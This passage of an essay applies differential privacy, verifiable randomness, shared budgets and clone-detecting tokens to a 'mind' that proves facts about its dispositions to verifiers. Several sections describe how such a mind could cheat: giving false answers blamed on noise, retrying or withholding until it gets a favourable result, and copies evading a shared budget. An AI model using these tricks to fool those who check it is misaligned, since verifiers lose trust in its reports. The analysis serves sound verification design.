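Such small changes add up. Suppose 20 dispositions are each linked in this way to the disposition to report a friend, and are otherwise unconnected. The mind answers one question about each of the 20 at ε = 1. Changing one of them alters only one answer, so an account that treats each disposition separately gives the whole series a loss of 1. It records no loss for the disposition to report a friend, because none of the answers used it. Yet a verifier who combines the 20 answers can guess that disposition correctly about 89 percent of the time.

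Bai and colleagues describe the same problem in data on infectious diseases. If a patient's relatives also caught the disease, their records are still evidence about the patient after the patient's own record is deleted. Deleting all the records would remove that evidence, but a release that had to look the same with and without them would be useless.

### No free lunch

The mind cannot protect its secrets against every possible correlation and still give answers of any use, as Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala showed in 2011. Under their "no free lunch" theorem, as stated in lecture slides from Duke University (2012), nobody can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assuming something about how the data arose and what an adversary already knows.

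This argument applies even if an answer is only slightly useful. Suppose an answer reliably distinguishes minds with few hostile dispositions from minds with many, and a verifier knows that minds from a certain maker would report a friend exactly when they have few hostile dispositions. The verifier can then learn from the answer whether a mind from that maker would report a friend. Similar knowledge could link the answer to any other secret with two possible values. The mind can rule this out only by assuming that no one has such knowledge, or by giving answers that don't distinguish between minds.

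The theorem also applies to ordinary differential privacy. Its inequality holds whatever the verifier knows, but it limits what one disposition adds to the answers, not everything the answers imply about that disposition. Pufferfish privacy becomes differential privacy when the adversary's possible beliefs are those that treat the entries as independent, as Bai and colleagues note, but a mind's dispositions are unlikely to be independent.

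Defenders of differential privacy reply that some of these inferences shouldn't count as breaches. In a 2021 working paper, Kenny and colleagues found that census data with added noise predicted voters' ethnicity from their names and addresses about as accurately as the original data, and argued that the noise might therefore not protect privacy. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues answered with the example of Mr. S, a smoker born after medical studies had established that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who learns that he smokes can infer that his risk of cancer is higher, but the studies didn't violate his privacy, because they didn't use his data.

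On this view, we should compare what people can infer with his data to what they could infer without it, rather than compare their beliefs before and after publication. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) also argues against the before-and-after comparison, because it would count every general discovery as a privacy violation.

Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2025), in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, test systems with a comparison of this kind. Each record has a public part and a protected part. A simulator is given the public part and guesses the protected part from how the two usually go together, and then the system runs on the result. If nobody can tell this output from the output on the real data, the system has revealed little beyond what the public part suggested. The simulator resembles the one in the definition of zero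 knowledge, except that the auditors actually build it.

Han and Wang question whether such inferences are harmless. In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, they point out that differential privacy assumes that learning about one person from other people's records is not a violation, and they investigate how much private information such inferences can disclose.

The reply is persuasive for facts about minds in general. If researchers study thousands of other minds and find that forgiving ones rarely report friends, they haven't invaded the privacy of a mind that took no part. The reply is much weaker when the evidence comes from the mind itself. Mr. S reveals that he has a higher risk of cancer when he tells an insurer that he smokes, even though the link between the two is public knowledge. In the example of the 20 dispositions, the rule connecting them to reporting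 friends may be public, but the verifier couldn't have applied it without the mind's own answers. A mind's budget should therefore include what its answers imply about its other dispositions.

### Named secrets and repeated answers

Pufferfish privacy accounts for these implications, but the total loss over several answers can exceed the sum of their separate losses. For example, the named secret might be whether the mind would report a friend. One proof shows that it would forgive a first offence, and another shows that it has either both dispositions or neither. Each proof alone can have a loss of zero, but together they reveal that the mind would report a friend.

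Bai and colleagues show that repeating even one question can be disastrous. In their example, adapted to minds, the mind publishes two complete profiles, always with a mind that would report a friend on the left and one that wouldn't on the right. One profile is its own, and the other is a decoy drawn at random from minds with the opposite disposition. A verifier who sees one such pair learns nothing about which profile is real. If the mind answers again with a new decoy, the profile that appears twice is the real one, and the verifier learns all 10,000 dispositions.

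They also prove that the losses add up simply, and keep doing so after any further processing of the answers, only if the mind satisfies additional inequalities like those of differential privacy between particular pairs of states. Naming the secrets therefore doesn't replace a differential privacy budget.

The practical method that follows is to use ordinary differentially private answers and calculate what they mean for the named secrets. The mind picks the b entries most closely connected to a secret, including the secret itself, and works out the most that all the other entries together could change a verifier's log-odds on it. Call this a(b). If each entry has a loss of ε, the loss on the secret is at most

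b × ε + a(b).

The mind can use whichever b gives the lowest total. Suppose its memories form a long chain of yes-or-no entries, where both values are equally common and each entry matches the one before it 90 percent of the time. If every entry has a loss of 0.01, Bai and colleagues' formula gives a loss of about 0.42 for any one memory once the verifier uses the connections between entries. The 33 nearest entries account for 0.33 of this and the rest of the chain for 0.09. Ten such answers have a total loss of about 3.4 instead of 4.2, because the mind has to count the rest of the chain only once.

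This is a large improvement on treating the whole chain as one group, but it depends on the connections fading quickly with distance. For a plan that shows clearly in 2,000 memories, a(b) stays high until b is close to 2,000. The mind also has to know how strong the connections are, and nobody has measured the a(b) curve for a mind. If the mind underestimates a(b) by 2 at the group size it chose, the true loss could be 2 higher than it believes.

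### Noise that neither side can choose

When answers are noisy, a mind that dislikes the true answer could give a false one and blame the noise. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, call the noise a possible smokescreen, since publishing it to prove honesty would reveal the true answer. They mix private randomness with public randomness and prove in zero knowledge that the answer used the mixture.

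For randomized response at ε = 1, the procedure could work as follows:

1. The mind commits to its state and to a secret number from 0 to 999, say 412.
2. The verifier then picks its own number, say 845, and sends it to the mind.
3. The mind adds the two and keeps the last three digits, which gives 257. If the result is below 731, it must give the true answer, and otherwise the opposite one.
4. The mind sends the answer with a proof that it followed these steps using the committed state and number.

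The sum is random if either side picks its number honestly. The verifier doesn't know the mind's number, so it can't tell whether the answer is true. The proof convinces the verifier that the procedure was honest, but its confidence in the fact itself can't rise from 50 percent to more than 73 percent.

An ordinary proof that the answer is a possible output would be worthless here, because both yes and no are possible. *VDDP* (2025) makes this point about randomised procedures in general. The prover must also fix its number before seeing the verifier's. Otherwise, as Sun, Imola and He (2026) show in *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*, it can try numbers until it gets an answer it likes, and each answer comes with a valid proof.

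Even with the right order, the mind sees the answer before sending it and could pretend the connection failed. If the verifier then lets it start again, a mind whose true answer is no has a 27 percent chance of getting a yes on each attempt, and a 96 percent chance of getting at least one yes over ten attempts. The verifier should therefore count a missing answer as an attempt.

A 2025 design called Verity prevents this kind of selection by keeping the answer encrypted until the verifier opens it. Sun and colleagues' design lets the prover withhold answers but is thousands of times faster. They tested it with two standard ways of reporting one item from a list of up to 4,095.

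| Design | Prover can see the answer first | Prover's time | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verity, one yes-or-no answer | No | 24 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Sun and colleagues, Hadamard Response | Yes | 0.10–0.11 seconds | about 0.01 seconds |
| Sun and colleagues, PI-RAPPOR | Yes | 0.23–0.25 seconds | about 0.015 seconds |

The messages in the faster design total about one kilobyte. Checking a million reports one after another would take 2.5 to 4.3 hours, compared with about 50 years for Verity.

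Sun and colleagues argue that withholding reports does limited damage in large surveys. They simulated a survey with a million participants and 4,095 categories, in which a tenth of the participants were dishonest. PI-RAPPOR's error was about 1.2 times its normal level when dishonest participants could only withhold reports, and about 122 times when they could invent them. This offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to trust one mind, because the benefit comes from having many participants and many categories. Sun and colleagues also note that yes-or-no answers don't offer the same advantage.

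Noisy counts can leak information because computers store numbers with limited precision. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) describes an attack on earlier protocols in which several parties jointly draw a standard noise value and then scale it. In a toy example, the original noise is always a multiple of 0.01 and the protocol multiplies it by 3, so the final noise is always a multiple of 0.03. A published count of 40.01 could then come from a true count of 41 but not from 40, so a single answer distinguishes two neighbouring minds with certainty. The paper's own protocol avoids this flaw by making the result match an exact noise value rounded to the computer's precision.

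Other systems prove larger calculations. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes Confidential-DPproof, which proves that someone used differential privacy to train a model, without revealing the data or the model. The paper also introduces proofs for PAC privacy, an alternative that automatically looks for the least noise that will protect the data and can need less noise than other methods.

A mind could combine verified noise with a yes-or-no proof. The mind and its partner would jointly generate noise of scale 25, and the mind would prove only whether its noisy count of hostile dispositions is below 500. A mind with 300 hostile dispositions would pass 99.98 percent of the time, and the partner wouldn't see the noisy count.

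In such a proof, the noise would be easier to handle than the count. Sun and colleagues' proofs involve at most about 7,000 elementary constraints. Participants choose their own inputs, so the proofs show that a report follows from the committed value, but not that the value is true. The mind would have to prove that it calculated the count from its committed state, by applying a program that recognises hostility to each of its 10,000 dispositions.

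## Who keeps the count across copies, verifiers and years?

A disclosure budget protects a secret only if someone counts every answer about it. This is easy within one conversation, because the mind and its partner both see the whole record. But a mind might have many copies, deal with thousands of partners and change its intentions over the years. The count for each conversation can then be correct but far below the total number of answers given about the secret.

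### Ten partners with one digit each

Suppose the example mind allows each partner one yes-or-no proof about its capitulation threshold, and ten partners each ask for a different binary digit of it. Each partner alone has at most a 2 in 1,024 chance of naming the level, but the ten can combine their answers to learn it exactly. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, call the underlying difficulty the copy problem: once people have a piece of information, usually no technical barrier stops them from passing it on.

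Noisy answers have the same weakness. Ten partners with a budget of 1 each can cause a total loss of 10 if they share what they hear, and the ten might be one person with ten accounts. The web already has this problem. *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a draft standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), gives each site its own budget for learning which advertisements a visitor has seen elsewhere. The draft warns that some companies can recognise the same person on many sites, such as by email address, and combine the budgets.

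*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Caulfield and colleagues, 2025) proves that separate budgets can fail even if the partners never share anything. One cause is that an answer to one partner can change what another partner finds. Suppose the first partner learns that the mind probably gives in to threats, and so threatens it. If a second partner then asks how many threats the mind remembers, the answer is also evidence about what the first partner was told, but the second partner's budget doesn't count that.

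The other cause is a shared limit in addition to each partner's own. Suppose each partner has a budget of 1, and the total for all partners is capped at 75. A hundred partners ask whether the mind would report a friend, and it answers by randomized response at ε = 0.5, which gives the true answer 62 percent of the time. This uses 50 of the shared budget and leaves enough for 50 more questions. Every partner who hears yes then asks a follow-up question at the same ε. If the mind would report a friend, about 62 partners want a follow-up and the shared budget runs out, but if it wouldn't, only about 38 do and some is left.

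A newcomer who knows how the others behave can now ask any question at ε = 0.5 and see whether the mind agrees to answer. From that alone, the newcomer can infer with about 99 percent accuracy whether the mind would report a friend. A budget of 1 should have limited a newcomer who started at even odds to 73 percent confidence.

A privacy filter can normally halt without revealing anything, but here it relies on a record that isn't public, so the newcomer can infer something from the halt about answers that other partners received. In the worst case, the excess loss grows in proportion to the number of partners. A single budget for everyone avoids this excess because those answers already count against it.

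### Fifty copies of one secret

Copies of a mind share every memory and disposition they had when they split. If each of fifty copies has its own privacy budget of 1, the total privacy loss for those shared memories can reach 50. A verifier who asks each copy whether it would report a friend, at ε = 1, gets fifty independent noisy answers about one fact. The majority answer is right more than 99.9 percent of the time, even though no copy exceeds its budget.

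Browsers have a mild version of this problem. Under the W3C draft, each browser instance manages its own budget, so someone who uses a laptop and a phone has two budgets. The draft allows instances to coordinate but doesn't require it.

The mind could divide its budget when it copies itself. If the total were 1, each of fifty copies would get 0.02, and a yes-or-no answer randomized to stay within that share would be right 50.5 percent of the time. Or the copies could stay in contact and share one budget, keeping a running total of what they have used. This wastes less of the budget, but it fails if a copy loses its connection, or if someone steals a copy and runs it without reporting how much it uses.

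Copies need a shared count only for the past they share. A copy that spends a year in another city forms memories the others lack, and it can have a separate budget for those memories, as long as they don't also reveal something about the dispositions it inherited.

### The first day a proof succeeds

Suppose a website asks a visitor every day to prove that they are over 18. The proof fails on 13 March 2027 and succeeds the next day. Each result reveals only a broad age band, but together the two show that the visitor was born on 14 March 2009. If the site's operator previously knew only that the visitor was 17, the daily checks have revealed about 8.5 bits of information. Monthly checks would have revealed about 3.6 bits.

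An intention can change in the same way, and even though it is a single yes or no, the date of the change may reveal its cause. Suppose a mind proves to its employer every morning that it intends to stay, and one morning it can't. The employer learns that the mind has changed its plans, and can also look up what happened the day before, such as a call from a competitor.

The mind could agree to prove its intention only once a quarter, so that the proofs would reveal the date of any change only to within three months. But this wouldn't help an employer who needs to know the intention today. The mind would also have to publish new commitments on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything had changed. If it published one only after a change, the timing would reveal when the change happened.

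### One budget that strangers can drain

A single budget shared by all partners protects the mind when partners combine what they learn, but any one partner can use it up. A rival who wanted the mind to lose a contract could ask it hundreds of trivial questions until it had no budget left to reassure the customer. Designers of advertising systems have studied this attack in detail.

The Attribution system in the W3C draft helps advertisers learn which advertisements lead to sales. A browser privately records the advertisements its user sees. When the user buys something, the shop requests a report, which the browser encrypts. A separate service combines many reports, adds noise and gives the shop only the totals. The browser counts each report against the shop's own privacy budget and against a global budget that covers all sites.

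A malicious site could register many domain names and redirect each visitor through them. The browser would treat each domain as a separate shop with its own budget. In Tholoniat and colleagues' main tests, the global budget was 8 and each site's was 1, so eight fake domains could use up the global budget in one visit. Honest shops would then receive empty reports about that visitor for the rest of the period.

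Big Bird, their defence, relies on a difference between honest and fake activity. Normally a person sees an advertisement on one site and later buys something on another, so each deduction from the budget takes two deliberate actions. Big Bird sets a quota for each site that shows advertisements and another for each site that sells things. It also limits how many new sites can get a quota from one user action, usually to two or three. If any budget or quota is too low, the browser leaves out that period's data and deducts nothing for it.

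The researchers simulated attacks using advertising records representing 1.4 million devices. Their attacker had 25 fake domains and as many visitors as the ten busiest sites in the data. The table shows the median error in honest advertisers' measurements. The ordinary attacker picks fake domains at random, while the all-knowing one can see how much of every quota remains on every device.

| Budgets in force | No attack | Ordinary attacker | All-knowing attacker |
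|---|---|---|---|
| One per site | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| One per site and a global one | 5.2% | 48.5% | about 48% |
| The same, with Big Bird's quotas | 5.2% | about 5.5% | 28.6% |

Real attackers would probably fall between the last two columns. Buying more domains hardly helps them, because the all-knowing attacker did about as much damage with 10 domains as with 100. The number of visitors matters much more. The error fell to 10.9 percent when the attacker had the traffic of the 41st to 50th busiest sites instead of the top ten.

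W3C has since adopted Big Bird's algorithm in its specification, which was still a working draft in September 2026. The project is controversial in the advertising industry. The trade publication Digiday reported that critics formally objected to the working group's charter, alleging conflicts of interest among its backers, and that W3C overruled the objections.

Tholoniat and colleagues treat the global budget as the real privacy guarantee, because the separate budgets don't have a sound one. W3C accepts their proof but relies mainly on the separate budgets and calls the global one a fallback, because a budget large enough for many sites gives only a weak privacy guarantee.

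The researchers' own figures support W3C's concern. They cautiously estimate that a global ε of 8 would cover the normal activity of 85 percent of devices, and that covering 99 percent would take an ε of 32. An ε of 8 already allows a verifier's odds to change by a factor of about 3,000. Similarly, if a mind had many honest partners, a global budget large enough to serve them all might be too large to protect it.

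A mind could still adapt Big Bird's defence by drawing on its global budget only for questions that are hard to ask in bulk. It might answer only partners who had put down a deposit or had already begun negotiating with it. As with refusals, the rule for whom to answer mustn't depend on the secret.

### A ledger and its keeper

A browser can keep the count for one device. Copies of a mind on many machines could keep an equivalent count in a central ledger that every copy consults before it answers. But whoever runs the ledger would see which partners asked which questions and when, and could work out what the mind was negotiating. Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem, in which an overseer of information becomes another party that could misuse it, and often knows more than anyone else.

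They suggest cryptographic checks as a partial solution, because these let an auditor confirm that a calculation followed the rules without seeing the data. A ledger for minds could hold only a commitment to the running total of leakage. Before each answer, a copy would prove in zero knowledge that the new total equals the old one plus the answer's leakage and is within the budget. The keeper would still see when the copies were active and could refuse to serve them. It would also have to ensure that only one total was current, or two copies could both add to the same old total.

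Google once proposed a budget to limit browser fingerprinting, a related problem. Websites can ask a browser for its screen size, language, fonts and many other details. Each is common on its own, but the combination often identifies the user. *Technical Comments on Privacy Budget* (Rescorla, 2021) cites a study of more than two million users in which 33.6 percent had a unique combination. Under Google's proposal, called Privacy Budget, the browser would count the bits of information each site had learned and give errors or vague answers once the site reached a limit. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, described this as its overarching strategy against fingerprinting.

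Rescorla, who worked at the rival browser maker Mozilla, argued that nobody could keep the count accurately. A screen's width and height are closely related, so counting both in full counts much of the same information twice. An accurate count would require a table of how often every combination of details occurs, and the browser's maker would have to fingerprint its own users to build it. In Chrome's description of the proposal, browsers would also send their measurements to a single service, which raises the recursive oversight problem again.

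The limit would also have broken websites unpredictably. A page often loads scripts from other companies, and those scripts could use up the page's budget before the page requested something it needed. A video call might work or fail depending on which script loaded first.

A tracker could use the budget itself to identify people. Researchers at Brave, another browser maker, noticed this in 2019, and Rescorla explains how it works. Suppose a browser has 40 details worth one bit each and a budget of 10 bits per site. On the first visit, the tracker reads ten details at random, which uses up the budget. On a later visit, it asks for all 40 and gets only the same ten. There are about 848 million ways to choose ten details out of 40, so the pattern can serve as an identifier carrying almost 30 bits, although the budget was supposed to limit the tracker to 10.

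If a mind dealt with partners under several names, a verifier could use up its budget on an unusual set of questions under one name and later recognise the mind under another by the questions it still refused to answer.

Google has abandoned the Privacy Budget proposal. In October 2025 it also announced, in its *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, that it would retire most of the larger privacy programme the proposal belonged to, including its own system for measuring advertisements. It gave low adoption as one reason.

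### Tokens that expose a clone

Cryptographers have developed a way to limit use without a ledger of who did what. Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006), in *How to Win the Clone Wars*, give the example of cars with sensors that report dangerous roads. The reports should be anonymous, or they would reveal where each driver goes. But then an attacker who captured one sensor could flood the service with false reports. Their solution works as follows:

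1. An issuer gives each user one "dispenser", which can produce n tokens in every time period. The issuer doesn't learn what the tokens look like.
2. To send a report, the user shows a token's serial number and proves in zero knowledge that it is one of the n valid tokens for that period. Nobody can tell which user it came from or which other tokens the same user has spent.
3. If the same serial number appears twice, anyone with both records can calculate the user's identity.

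The last step uses an idea from electronic cash. In a simplified version, the user's identity is the number 412 and the token contains a hidden number, 37. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and the user replies with 412 + 5 × 37 = 597, along with a proof that the calculation is correct. The verifier doesn't know the hidden number, so it can't work out the identity from 597. If the user spends the token again, a second verifier might pick 8 and receive 708. The replies differ by 111 and the random numbers by 3, so the hidden number is 111 / 3 = 37 and the identity is 412.

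This could bind copies of a mind, because they would all inherit the same dispenser and share its n tokens. Fifty copies could take 20 tokens each from a supply of 1,000 when they split, with no need to communicate again. If they chose tokens at random instead, there would be a 71 percent chance that at least two copies had picked the same token after each had used just one. A mind restored from a backup might reuse a token by accident, since it wouldn't remember using it. Camenisch and colleagues describe an extended version that tolerates a set number of such mistakes.

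The tokens track the number of uses, not how much information each use reveals. Camenisch and colleagues leave open what the reports themselves reveal. A mind would therefore have to decide how many tokens each answer requires, for example one token for every 0.01 of ε.

A bigger obstacle is that the method relies on honest verifiers, who must demand a token each time and compare serial numbers. A road service has good reason to do this, but a verifier who is curious about a mind wants more answers and would accept a proof without a token. Even if honest verifiers catch a copy that exceeds its limit, the secret has already leaked. Revealing the copy's identity is also no punishment if its partners already knew who it was, although the issuer could cancel its dispenser.

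Giving the tokens to the verifiers might work better. The mind's copies would answer only questions that came with a token, and a verifier that used the same token with two copies would reveal its identity. The copies would still need to compare serial numbers, but their list wouldn't show which honest verifier had asked which question. This would limit how much each verifier could ask, but it wouldn't stop verifiers from pooling their answers. The issuer would also have to prevent one person from collecting ten token dispensers.

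### Giving the same noisy answer again

A mind that stores a noisy answer can repeat it without further loss of privacy. RAPPOR, which Google introduced in 2014 to collect statistics from browsers, also stores noisy answers, but adds a second layer of noise to each report. Someone who collects enough reports can average away the second layer, but that reveals only the stored noisy answer.

Stored noise would also help with copies. If the mind calculated its noise from a secret number in its state and the exact wording of the question, all fifty copies would give the same noisy answer without communicating, so the loss would be 1 instead of 50. But a verifier could get fresh noise by rewording the question, so the mind would have to restrict verifiers to a fixed list of questions. It also couldn't let each verifier help choose the noise, as in verified randomized response. It would need one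 public random number for each question, drawn once for everyone.

The protection weakens when the secret changes. Suppose the mind stores two noisy answers about whether it would report a friend, one for when it would and one for when it wouldn't, and each has a 75 percent chance of being true. If its willingness changes, there is a 62.5 percent chance that its public answer changes too. The verifier then knows the exact day of the change, because the stored answers themselves stay fixed. If the public answer went from no to yes, a verifier with no earlier opinion can be 90 percent sure that the mind became willing. RAPPOR's second layer makes the date less certain, but someone who compares the averages before and after can still estimate it.

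Another drawback, Rescorla points out, is that noise that stays the same can itself identify a browser. Twenty stored yes-or-no answers can form about a million patterns, so partners might recognise a mind that came back under a new name.

### What a renewed budget gives up

A budget that refills lets a mind keep answering, but it no longer limits the total loss. Apple's early use of differential privacy is the best-known case. In 2016 Apple announced it would add noise on users' devices before collecting data about the words and emoji they typed, but it didn't publish its budget. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out the budget by decompiling the software, reading its configuration files and watching it run.

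Each item Apple's software sent had a privacy loss (ε) of 1 or 2, in line with academic practice. But the software could send up to 14 items a day: two new words at 2 each, and ten app links, one emoji and one search hint at 1 each. That allowed a total loss of 16 a day, and the allowance reset daily. Over a year the permitted loss came to 5,840, which is effectively no limit. Tang and colleagues called on Apple to set meaningful limits for both the day and the lifetime of the device.

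Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* concedes that many observations of one user could in theory reveal that user's activity, but says that the company doesn't attach identifiers to the data. Nobody can add up a person's reports without knowing which ones came from that person. The digital rights group Access Now welcomed the lack of identifiers but noted that the privacy loss, measured by epsilon, still had no long-run limit. It argues that privacy budgets must be permanent to mean anything. Apple's defence would be weaker for a mind, because a mind's partners usually know whom they are questioning.

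The W3C draft also has a weekly budget, but ties it to the week in which the browser recorded an advertisement, not the week in which a site asks about it. Each new week's data gets its own budget, which never refills. W3C calls the choice of a week largely arbitrary. Longer periods lower the overall rate of privacy loss, but make sites more likely to run out of budget and have to wait.

A mind could likewise give each week's memories their own permanent budget. This would work well for a secret confined to one week, such as what someone said at a meeting, but badly for a lasting disposition or plan. Those leave traces in every week's memories, so each new budget would let verifiers learn more about them. Even an allowance of 1 a year adds up to 30 over thirty years, enough to change a verifier's odds by a factor of about ten trillion.

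To protect a lasting secret, the mind could instead halve its allowance each year, using at most 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third. The total would never exceed 1, no matter how many years passed. But by the tenth year the allowance would be about 0.001, and a yes-or-no answer at that level would be right only 50.02 percent of the time.
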